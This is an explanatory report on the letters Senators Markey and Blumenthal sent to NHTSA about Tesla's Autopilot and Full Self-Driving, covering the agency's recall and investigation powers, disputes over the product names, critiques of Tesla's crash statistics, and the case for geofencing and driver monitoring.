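# Senators' letters to NHTSA about Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

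## The letters and the powers of the agency that received them

Between April 2021 and June 2026, two Democratic senators, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, sent five letters about driving automation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. The senators also discussed other companies, but their recurring subject was Tesla and its two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). They wanted NHTSA to investigate crashes and limit where the systems can operate. They also wanted better crash data and an end to product names and safety claims they considered misleading.

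Each letter followed events in the news. The first, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2021), came five days after a fatal Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, where police at first believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2022) issued the second on the day NHTSA released data on more than 500 crashes of cars with automated features. The Office of Senator Ed Markey (2024) issued the April 2024 letter, which four more senators signed, after Tesla recalled Autopilot and after a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian. Reports of Teslas misreading railway crossings prompted the letter from the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2025), and a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety statistics prompted the one from the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026).

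In August 2021 the senators also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal and Markey Call for FTC Investigation into Tesla's Misleading Advertising*). The following February they sent six questions to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2022). Both signed a thirteen-senator letter about staff cuts at the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department. That letter mentions NHTSA's Tesla investigators in passing (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2025). In September 2026 a House Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, took up the subject of drivers asleep at the wheel (Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel*, 2026).

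| Date | Addressee | Signers | Main request | Reply deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2021 | NHTSA (Steven Cliff), copy to the National Transportation Safety Board | Blumenthal, Markey | Investigate the Spring crash fully and recommend corrective action | – |
| 18 August 2021 | FTC (Lina Khan) | Blumenthal, Markey | Investigate Tesla's advertising of its driving systems | – |
| 8 February 2022 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Blumenthal, Markey | Explain rolling stops, false braking and driver monitoring | 22 February 2022 |
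| 15 June 2022 | NHTSA (Steven Cliff) | Blumenthal, Markey | Use every investigative and regulatory power | – |
| 18 April 2024 | NHTSA (Sophie Shulman) | Markey, Blumenthal, Welch, Warren, Luján, Sanders | Confine driving systems to the conditions they were built for | – |
| 20 February 2025 | Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | Thirteen senators, including Markey and Blumenthal | Account for staff cuts in the department | 13 March 2025 |
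| 29 September 2025 | NHTSA (Jonathan Morrison) | Markey, Blumenthal | Open a formal investigation of FSD at railway crossings | 20 October 2025 |
| 16 June 2026 | NHTSA (Jonathan Morrison) | Markey, Blumenthal | Examine Tesla's safety claims and widen crash reporting | 6 July 2026 |
| 9 September 2026 (announced the next day) | Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | Krishnamoorthi | Act on misuse of Autopilot and FSD by inattentive drivers | 30 September 2026 |

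Blumenthal and Markey had worked on the subject before. In May 2018 they questioned carmakers and technology companies about testing driverless cars on public roads, as they noted in *Blumenthal & Markey Call for Swift NHTSA Investigative & Enforcement Action* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal). In 2020 Markey called on Tesla to rename Autopilot. Their December 2023 letter to Musk was about suspension and steering parts rather than automation (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2023).

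### What Autopilot and Full Self-Driving do

Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and matches its speed to the surrounding traffic. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla's website describes FSD as able to drive people "almost anywhere" and handle navigation, lane changes, steering and parking. FSD also responds to traffic lights and signs, but a human must supervise it throughout. Tesla now sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

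SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human is still the driver and has to watch the road. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system does all the driving, at least under set conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 and drive with no human supervising from the driver's seat.

Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2 systems, even though FSD may complete an entire trip without the driver touching the wheel. The line between Level 2 and Level 3 depends on who has to watch the road, not on how many manoeuvres the car can perform. Tesla accepts this description. Carrier Management (2022) reported that the company, in its reply to the senators' 2022 questions, wrote that both systems need the driver's "constant monitoring and attention". Jonathan Morrison, who now heads NHTSA, took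 the same view before his confirmation. He wrote in answers to senators that with driver assistance, a human is driving at all times and is responsible for the car's safe operation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025). More than half of the 2023 model-year vehicles sold in the United States had a Level 2 system, so any general rule on Level 2 would reach most of the industry.

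Every driving system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker designed it to work. Some Level 2 systems are designed for highways, where there is no cross-traffic. An automated driving system has to stay inside its domain because nobody in the car has to watch the road, and according to Morrison it needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves. But the six senators pointed out in the April 2024 letter that many cars let drivers switch on a Level 2 system outside its domain. A manufacturer can prevent this by geofencing, which uses location data to block the system outside approved roads or areas. It can also rely on driver monitoring, which uses sensors and warnings to check that the driver is paying attention.

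### What NHTSA can do about them

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. The standards cover physical components such as headlights, seats and the steering wheel. A company that complies with them faces no further federal requirement before putting a Level 2 system or a fully driverless car on public roads.

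Tesla's Cybercab is a recent example of the sequence. On 3 September 2026 the company began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of these cars, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had told NHTSA that it had certified them as compliant with every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit query the same day, when the cars were already carrying customers. It said in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it would examine the technical data behind the certification, including how far it relied on Tesla's decision that certain standards did not apply.

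NHTSA regulates cars already on the road mainly through the law on defects. Under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its vehicle has a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety must notify the agency and begin a recall within five days. The defect can be in the vehicle's design, construction or performance, including its software. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles because FSD let them roll slowly through stop signs, as the company had intentionally programmed it to do.

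NHTSA can look for a defect even when the manufacturer sees none. It starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators collect complaints and demand information from the company. For its evaluation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports when it sent Tesla its questions. The investigators were assessing whether FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings, and whether its warnings are early and conspicuous enough for a driver to step in. The warnings matter a good deal for Level 2 systems. Morrison told senators that manufacturers have to guard against foreseeable misuse and that failing to do so can itself be a defect, so a company cannot end the inquiry by saying that the driver was supposed to be watching.

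If the evidence warrants it, the agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, a longer and more technical study. NHTSA opened a probe of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, and by September 2026 an engineering analysis of the same problem covered about 3.2 million Teslas and nine incidents, one of them fatal. When investigators find a defect, they usually press the manufacturer into a recall. NHTSA can order one if the company refuses, but it must first complete a formal process and may then have to defend the order in court.

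This process took more than two years for Autopilot. NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, upgraded it in June 2022 and obtained a recall of two million cars in December 2023. Tesla carried out the recall through an over-the-air software update. Such updates are quick to install but hard to evaluate from outside the company. If NHTSA doubts that a completed recall fixed the defect, it can open an inquiry called a recall query.

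NHTSA can also write a new safety standard, which would bind every manufacturer in advance, but this is much slower. A standard has to be objective, practicable and based on research that the agency may need to carry out itself, and the public must have a chance to comment. Senator Gary Peters, in his questions to Morrison, cited studies that found writing a standard takes more than five years on average. Senator Maria Cantwell counted 19 vehicle safety requirements that Congress had ordered and NHTSA had not finished. The rule the senators asked for, which would confine systems to their design domain, would therefore be far more demanding than another investigation.

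Staffing limits both kinds of work. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell later said that the agency had lost a quarter of its employees and launched 41 percent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024.

Finally, the agency can demand information. Under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 and has since amended, companies must report crashes of cars with automated features. They must report a wider range of crashes for automated driving systems than for Level 2 systems, where they must report only serious ones. A Level 2 crash counts if the system was on at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before.

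By January 2025 Tesla had reported over 1,600 crashes, more than four in five of all those involving driver assistance, according to MPR News (2025). Its large share may partly reflect that it has many more cars on the road using such technology than its competitors do and collects far more crash data from them. Many other vehicles lack the equipment to record a crash completely. Companies also do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the counts alone. NHTSA uses the order as an early warning of possible defects, which is how the 14 crash reports came into the FSD evaluation. In late 2024 Donald Trump's transition team recommended abolishing the order, but Morrison told Peters the following summer that he would support keeping it.

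NHTSA has no general authority over advertising. The senators conceded in the April 2024 letter from Senator Ed Markey's office that it "may be outside NHTSA's jurisdiction", and they asked the agency to coordinate with other regulators instead. The FTC and the states regulate deceptive marketing, and California has a law against advertising driver assistance as self-driving. NHTSA may still address a product name indirectly if investigators conclude that the name encourages misuse the manufacturer should have foreseen, but it would then be acting on the misuse rather than the marketing.

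### The force of a senator's letter

A letter that members of Congress send in their own names is a request, however many of them sign, so none of the letters in the table obliged its recipient to act. NHTSA can legally answer late or not at all, and it does not have to open an investigation because two senators ask for one. The agency said only that it had received the June 2026 letter and was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). When senators wrote to the FTC in 2021, its spokesman confirmed receipt and declined to comment, according to Roll Call's *Senators urge FTC to investigate Tesla Autopilot marketing* (2021). Tesla also had no duty to reply, but it answered the letter to Musk ten days after the senators' deadline.

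Senate committees and subcommittees can subpoena documents and witnesses, so a committee chair's request for records always carries the possibility of a subpoena. Individual members cannot issue subpoenas, and the majority party controls the committees. Markey and Blumenthal were both on the Commerce Committee, which oversees NHTSA, when they wrote in 2021 and June 2022. Democrats held the Senate majority from January 2021 until January 2025, but the two signed all their letters from those years simply as senators. By June 2026 they were in the minority, and the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026) listed only Markey as a member of the committee. A subpoena to NHTSA or Tesla would by then have needed Republican support.

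Questions for the record, which members submit in writing after a hearing, give a single senator somewhat more leverage. The answers become part of the hearing's official record. These questions are also worded as requests. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Questions Submitted for the Record* (2025) went to Secretary Duffy with a note that the committee "requests" answers by a certain date. But a nominee has a strong reason to reply, because he needs the Senate's votes. Morrison answered the questions senators sent him after his hearing of 16 July 2025, including one from Markey on geofencing. Many of his answers committed him to very little ("If confirmed, I will follow the law"), and he declined to describe his previous work at Apple, citing non-disclosure agreements. His promise on the Standing General Order was a plain "Yes", which has no legal force but which senators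 can quote back to him.

Congress has to legislate to bind the agency, and even then someone has to check that it complies. The law requires NHTSA to send Congress two reports a year on the progress of its safety rules. In November 2025, ten senators, including Markey and Blumenthal, complained in a letter that none had arrived that year (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2025). Markey and Blumenthal have also tried to turn some of their requests into law. In December 2025, they introduced the Stay in Your Lane Act, which would bar self-driving technology from operating outside the conditions it was designed for. A month later, Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require makers of autonomous vehicles to report the miles their cars travel.

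## Misleading names and safety statistics

The senators have repeatedly argued since 2021 that the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and Tesla executives' claims about them, overstate what the systems can do. They say that drivers who believe these claims stop watching the road, and that some of them crash. They therefore see the misleading names as a safety problem that NHTSA should address alongside the agencies that police advertising. California officials have ruled that the names are misleading, but it is harder to show that the names cause crashes, and harder still to say what NHTSA could do about them.

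### Whether the names and claims overstate the technology

In the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Markey Call for FTC Investigation Into Tesla's Misleading Advertising*, the senators pointed the FTC to a 2019 YouTube video that Tesla had titled "Full Self-Driving". It showed a Tesla driving on its own and had more than 18 million views by August 2021. Tesla knew that nobody could buy a fully autonomous car at the time. One of its lawyers had told the California Department of Motor Vehicles the previous December that the technology was only at Level 2, Roll Call reported.

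Rohan Patel, Tesla's senior director of public policy, replied on 4 March to the senators' February 2022 letter to Musk. He wrote that Autopilot and FSD help customers to "drive safer than the average driver in the U.S.", according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Defends Autopilot Safety in Response to Senators*. Tesla's figures were one crash for every 4.31 million miles on Autopilot and one for every 484,000 miles in the country as a whole, a ratio of almost nine to one. But Autopilot is a highway system, and cars crash far less often per mile on highways than on city streets, which may explain much of the difference. The senators called the reply "more evasion and deflection". They had given no figures of their own for Tesla's "troubling safety track record", as InsideEVs pointed out in *Tesla Pens Letter To US Senators Defending Its Autopilot & FSD Beta*.

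Tesla usually defends itself by saying that it tells drivers to supervise, and the fine print on its website includes this instruction. But its executives have sometimes suggested otherwise. Musk told a shareholder meeting in November 2025 that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text and drive, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management republished in May 2026. Six months after the meeting, Tesla had not allowed drivers to text.

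Administrative law judge Juliet Cox presided over five days of hearings in July 2025 on California's challenge to the names, according to Liedtke, in *California threatens Tesla with 30-day suspension of sales license for deceptive self-driving*. The Daily Dot reported her conclusion that a reasonable consumer would probably believe, wrongly, that a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" can travel safely without a driver's constant attention. Electrek (2026) quoted her finding that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

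The DMV adopted Cox's findings on both names on 16 December 2025. She had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department left the manufacturing licence in place and said it would suspend the dealer licence if Tesla did not deal with the name Autopilot within 60 days (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

The California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had complied by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state and would keep its licences. Carscoops (2026) reported that Tesla had discontinued the feature in the United States and Canada, while KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) said it had been renamed "Traffic Aware Cruise Control". By then Tesla had already asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order. It argued that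 the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Konnath (2026) in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*.

Tesla still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" under that name in the United States, but it can evidently market the product under a plainer one. In October 2026, while seeking regulators' approval in Europe, it began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

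The senators have twice misstated this history. In April 2024, six of them wrote that California had "banned Tesla from advertising its vehicles as 'self-driving'" (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2024). They cited a December 2022 newspaper article about a new state law that "effectively bans" the practice. Other outlets read the law the same way, as in *Tesla can no longer use the term "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) in California* (Bishop, 2022). But Tesla kept using the term. When the senators wrote, the DMV's accusations were about five months old, and the hearing was more than a year away.

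In September 2025, Markey and Blumenthal wrote that Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name following NHTSA's October 2024 investigation (Office of Senator Ed Markey), but the label is older. KFI AM 640 reported in February 2026 that Tesla had used it, inconsistently, for more than two years. According to the California DMV, Tesla adopted it after the department filed accusations against the company in November 2023.

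### Whether the names cause crashes

The 2021 letter to the FTC contained one direct example of a driver who took Tesla's claims at face value. California police had arrested a man for riding in the back seat of his Tesla on the highway with Autopilot on, and he cited Musk's statements to justify it. The senators also counted at least 11 deaths since 2015 in crashes with Autopilot active, but a death count does not show what the drivers believed or where those beliefs came from.

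NHTSA's engineering analysis of Autopilot, which led to the December 2023 recall, is better evidence. The agency reviewed 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. This is good evidence that drivers rely on Autopilot too much and that people die as a result.

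The evidence for blaming the name is weaker, because NHTSA's main finding was that Autopilot's controls and warnings were inadequate for a system that needs constant supervision. The agency also criticised the name, noting that rival carmakers use terms like "driver assist" and that "Autopilot" can mislead consumers into expecting more, according to a summary in The Donut (2024). But that criticism doesn't show how many crashes a plainer name would have prevented. Weak safeguards are also common in the industry. The senators cited a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that 11 of 14 driver-assistance systems did a poor job of guarding against distraction or complacency. Renaming Autopilot without improving its driver monitoring might have changed little.

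In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Tesla owners could not sue as a class over the company's self-driving claims because they had not proved that every class member saw the same statement on its website (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The owners have asked the full court to take up the case (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

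### Which agency should act

Before the senators raised Tesla's advertising with the FTC, two consumer groups had asked the agency in 2018 to investigate Autopilot's marketing, Roll Call reported. That year, NHTSA also sent Musk a cease-and-desist letter over his safety claims and asked the FTC to look into them. Blumenthal said in 2021 that he would be "surprised and disappointed" if the FTC did not open an investigation. By late May 2026, the FTC had brought no enforcement action against Tesla, according to Reuters.

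The senators have not been consistent about NHTSA's role. In April 2024 they conceded that advertising might be outside the agency's jurisdiction, but in September 2025 they asked it to consider requiring Tesla to adopt a name that does not mislead drivers. They cited no legal authority for such a requirement, and the footnote to the request refers to their own letter to the FTC.

NHTSA has treated marketing as relevant to misuse. In 2024 an agency official named Magno complained to Tesla about seven posts or reposts on its X account, according to ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. He wrote that they showed "disengaged driver behavior" and might encourage people to see FSD as a "chauffeur or robotaxi". But when Reuters asked about Tesla's safety claims two years later, NHTSA referred the questions to the FTC, which declined to comment.

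The jurisdiction objection is therefore a good answer to a demand that NHTSA rename FSD, but not to a demand that it consider the name in a defect investigation.

### Tesla's safety statistics

The senators' case would be much weaker if FSD prevented many more crashes than over-reliance caused, and Tesla says it does. Its chief financial officer claimed in July 2025 that a car on FSD was "10x safer". The chair of its board repeated the figure at a meeting in November, where Musk showed a chart with a claimed 85 percent reduction in crashes. Reuters interviewed 11 traffic-safety researchers who had reviewed Tesla's method, and ten said its safety report amounted to misleading marketing.

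Markey and Blumenthal's letter of 16 June 2026 drew heavily on Reuters and made four criticisms of Tesla's method (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026). The most damaging is that Tesla compared two different kinds of crash. For its own cars, it counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but for the rest of the country it counted crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. The same federal data included airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made a proper comparison.

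Suppose that Teslas and other cars are equally safe, with each group having 150 tow-away crashes and 50 airbag crashes per 100 million miles.

| Comparison (all figures assumed) | Teslas | Other cars | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes for both | 50 (one per 2 million miles) | 50 (one per 2 million miles) | None |
| Airbag crashes for Teslas, tow-away crashes for others | 50 (one per 2 million miles) | 150 (one per 667,000 miles) | Three times safer |

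Teslas look three times safer in the second row even though both groups crash equally often. If there is a real difference, the mismatch multiplies it:

claimed ratio = like-for-like ratio × (tow-away crashes ÷ airbag crashes among other cars)

Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid Tesla's calculation for Reuters, using airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison. Tesla's safety advantage fell from ten times to about three, so the mismatch had inflated it by a factor of roughly 3.3. In November 2025, Tesla revised its method to leave out Autopilot but kept the mismatched comparison. It now claims that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver. Dividing seven by 3.3 gives about two, but this is only a rough estimate because Benedetti corrected the earlier figures.

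Even a corrected ratio would overstate FSD's safety, because Tesla compares its own cars with a much older fleet. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average US vehicle. Newer cars from almost every manufacturer have features such as automatic emergency braking, so some of Tesla's advantage comes from its cars being newer. The senators are right about the direction of this bias, but neither they nor Reuters estimated its size.

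The third criticism concerns drivers who take over just before a crash. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas NHTSA's Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel eight seconds before impact, Tesla leaves the crash out of its statistics but must still report it to NHTSA if it is serious enough. A longer window also includes crashes that the driver caused after switching the system off. NHTSA needs to err on the side of inclusion when it looks for defects, but a fair safety statistic might use a window somewhere in between. Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret, but it could show how much the choice matters by publishing the results for both windows.

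Tesla also relies on cars to transmit their own crash data, and it acknowledges that poor cellular coverage or damaged equipment can prevent this. The senators concluded that the most serious crashes may be the most likely to be missing from this data. That is plausible, and they cited reports that it had happened in several fatal crashes. If such cases are rare, they would barely change the overall crash rate, but they could greatly affect a claim about lives saved. Federal crash reports are less affected by this problem because companies must also report crashes they learn of from lawsuits, customers or the press.

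The senators did not mention that miles driven on FSD are easier than average, which may be a bigger weakness in Tesla's statistics. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, according to Tesla's own data, and can switch it off when traffic gets difficult. A person also supervises during those miles, so the figures do not measure how safely FSD would drive alone. Waymo, by contrast, compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for road type. Neither Tesla's published statistics nor the criticisms of them establish whether FSD is safer or more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

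### The senators' own crash count

Markey and Blumenthal had used crash data carelessly themselves. In their June 2022 letter to NHTSA, they wrote that "a staggering 273" of 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance had occurred in Teslas, and that this reaffirmed their concerns (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2022). That is 70 percent of the crashes, but they did not mention how many miles the cars had driven. If Teslas had also driven, for example, 70 percent of all miles using driver assistance, their crash rate would have been average.

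The senators also did not account for the fuller crash data that Tesla collects from its cars. In 2026, they quoted NHTSA's warning that the reported counts are not adjusted for miles driven, which also applies to the 273 crashes. That count was a fair reason to investigate Tesla, but it could not show that Autopilot was more dangerous than its rivals.

### The data the senators want

In June 2026 Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to expand the Standing General Order so that outsiders could check claims like Tesla's. Companies would have to report the miles their vehicles travel, the number of vehicles on the road, and the road type and conditions. They would also have to provide the data and methods behind any public safety claim. The senators also wanted companies to report incidents that don't involve a crash, such as traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles.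 They asked NHTSA to answer five questions by 6 July, including whether it had evaluated Tesla's statistics or requested the underlying data.

NHTSA had rejected most of these ideas three weeks earlier in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about renewing the order's paperwork approval. The agency said the order was not designed to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It said adding mileage would alter the order's focus on defects and increase the reporting burden, and that investigators could request mileage when they needed it. It also declined to require reports of near misses or independent checks of the data. It kept the 30-second window to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are unsure whether the system is on. It considered marketing outside the scope of the proceeding.

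This position makes sense if the aim is only to find defects, since investigators can see that a car has driven through a red light without knowing a crash rate. But they need a crash rate to judge whether drivers using FSD crash more often than they otherwise would, and the public needs one to check Tesla's advertising. The objection about burden is weaker for mileage than for near misses, because a company that advertises its miles per crash has already added up its miles. Waymo has supported giving regulators this figure, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025).

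In April 2024, House members complained that NHTSA had declined to improve its reporting requirements for autonomous vehicles (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2024). NHTSA reduced those requirements in April 2025. Companies now have five days to report severe crashes and can report lesser ones monthly. They no longer have to report minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a car with an automated driving system, unless the damage probably exceeds $1,000. If the only reason to report a crash is that a vehicle was towed, companies must report it for an automated driving system but not for a Level 2 system such as FSD. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319 under the previous approval. It also plans to write the order into its permanent regulations, which would give the senators another chance to argue that companies should report mileage.

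The senators have a stronger case on secrecy than their wording suggests. In their fifth question, they asked why NHTSA lets Tesla "redact all details" of its crashes. That is an exaggeration, since NHTSA publishes the reports each month after removing personal information and whatever companies claim as confidential business information. But Tesla does withhold details that would help outsiders understand its crashes, including those of its robotaxis, as Gioino noted in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (2026). NHTSA says federal law requires it to protect confidential information. It also limits what companies may claim as confidential under the order, and has promised to keep reviewing whether it can release more.

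Congress could settle the question of mileage by passing Markey's AV Safety Data Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin of California had already introduced in the House in July 2025. The bill also covers unplanned stoppages and crashes that injure people (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2026). The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day Markey introduced it, and LegiList's *AV Safety Data Act* lists no action since. The bill's sponsors describe it as a bill about autonomous vehicles, but Tesla's disputed statistics come from a system that still needs a driver.

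## Limiting where and how the systems can be used

Plainer names and honest statistics might make drivers more careful, but drivers could still switch on Autopilot or FSD almost anywhere. In April 2024, six senators asked NHTSA for a rule restricting every driving system to its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for. Under the rule, drivers could not switch on a Level 2 system outside those conditions.

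Driver monitoring limits how people use the system, while a domain limit restricts where they can use the system, however attentive they are.

Suppose a company designs a lane-keeping system for highways with no cross-traffic, and a driver uses it on a rural road with junctions. A lorry turns across the road and the system fails to brake. Geofencing would have prevented the system from starting on that road, so the driver would have been steering. If the company had relied on driver monitoring alone, the system would have started, and the driver's safety would have depended on a warning that came early enough to act on.

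| Situation | Geofencing to highways | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver, road with cross-traffic | Blocks the system | Allows it |
| Distracted driver, road with cross-traffic | Blocks the system | Warns the driver, may lock the system |
| Distracted driver, approved highway | Allows it | Warns the driver, may lock the system |
| Attentive driver, approved highway, ice | Allows it | Allows it |

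A similar crash killed someone in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a Tesla Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural highway with cross-traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Tesla says it designed Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions. Either geofencing or monitoring that kept the driver's eyes on the road could therefore have prevented the crash.

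### What NHTSA found in the Autopilot crashes

The Warrenton crash was one of the 956 in NHTSA's engineering analysis of Autopilot. Investigators excluded 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was irrelevant for some other reason. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for example on a wet road. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

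All 13 of the fatal crashes were frontal collisions. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible before impact in 109 frontal collisions. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. NHTSA could trace the driver's reaction in 135 incidents, and in 82 percent of these the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

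These drivers had met Tesla's monitoring requirements at the time. Investigators compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it monitored drivers weakly while letting them use Autopilot very freely. When a driver tried to steer, Autopilot also resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems tested paused and resumed by themselves. This gave drivers a reason not to make small steering corrections.

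The findings strongly support better monitoring. They provide less support for geofencing because the published analysis does not sort the crashes by type of road, which leaves it unclear how many happened away from the highways Autopilot was meant for. The agency did find that drivers had used the system on slippery roads against Tesla's recommendations. A rule covering those crashes would need the car to sense road conditions as well as its location, since a map cannot show whether a road is wet.

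### What the recall changed

Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but accepted a recall on 5 December 2023, Digital Dealer reported. The new software made visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It also suspended Autosteer use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla promised additional checks when a driver used the feature off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. The company had evidently accepted that the type of road mattered, but it did not block Autosteer on any type of road.

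NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 affected vehicles, or almost 99 percent, as remedied with the update. Any remaining weakness is therefore in the software, not in how many owners installed it.

Consumer Reports tried the update on its own Model S within days. Kelly Funkhouser, who helps run its vehicle testing, said the software "doesn't go far enough to prevent misuse", according to TechYes' *Teslas autopilot fix doesnt go far enough* (2023). She could still use Autopilot with the cabin camera covered, and noticed no difference when using Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. Gizmodo reported that Consumer Reports also found that the new warnings, which appear on the centre screen, drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, ran his own test and wrote that he didn't feel much safer, according to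 CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Continues After Software Update* (2023).

These tests were small, but NHTSA's investigators had similar trouble. In May 2024, during a recall query into the remedy, they told Tesla they could find no difference between the attention warnings before and after the update, according to Fortune (2024). Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

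### The senators' case for a rule

In the April 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Ed Markey, the senators used the recall to argue that NHTSA should write a regulation. They begin by arguing that drivers grow complacent and rely on a system that usually works. Tesla answers that the driver is responsible, and its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, requires a "fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel. The crash analysis shows that many drivers did not follow that instruction, so the senators are right about complacency. But drivers also grow complacent on highways, and a rule limiting where the system can be used would still allow it there. Complacency is therefore a better reason to demand effective driver monitoring.

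The senators then argued that distraction is especially dangerous outside the design domain. This makes sense, since the driver has to handle whatever the system wasn't built for. The Warrenton crash shows that the danger is real, but not how common it is. The senators gave no crash rates, and none can be calculated without mileage by type of road. Drivers may watch more closely on a busy street than on an empty highway, and crashes at lower speeds are usually less severe. Blocking the system outside its design domain would also remove any help it gives attentive drivers there.

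Geofencing is feasible. General Motors restricts Super Cruise, and Ford restricts BlueCruise, to roads the companies have mapped in advance, according to a summary by Markey's office quoted in Briefly's *Tesla would have to rein in FSD under new Democratic bill*. The senators have been inconsistent about how common the practice is. They wrote in their letter that "some" Level 2 systems had the safeguard and that in many vehicles nothing stopped drivers from going outside the domain. Fifteen months later, Markey wrote that almost every manufacturer except Tesla restricted its systems. A rule would impose mapping costs on much of the industry if the letter was right, but would mostly affect Tesla if Markey's later description was right.

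The senators also complained that recalls come too late. When Tesla recalled Autopilot, Markey and Blumenthal called the step "egregiously overdue" in a statement from Senator Markey's office (2023). The Warrenton crash supports this complaint, because it happened almost two years after NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021. But new safety standards take more than five years on average, so a rule begun then would probably have come even later than the recall. The senators wanted NHTSA to use rules as well as recalls. A rule would cover every manufacturer and every future system, while the Autopilot recall covered only Tesla's cars.

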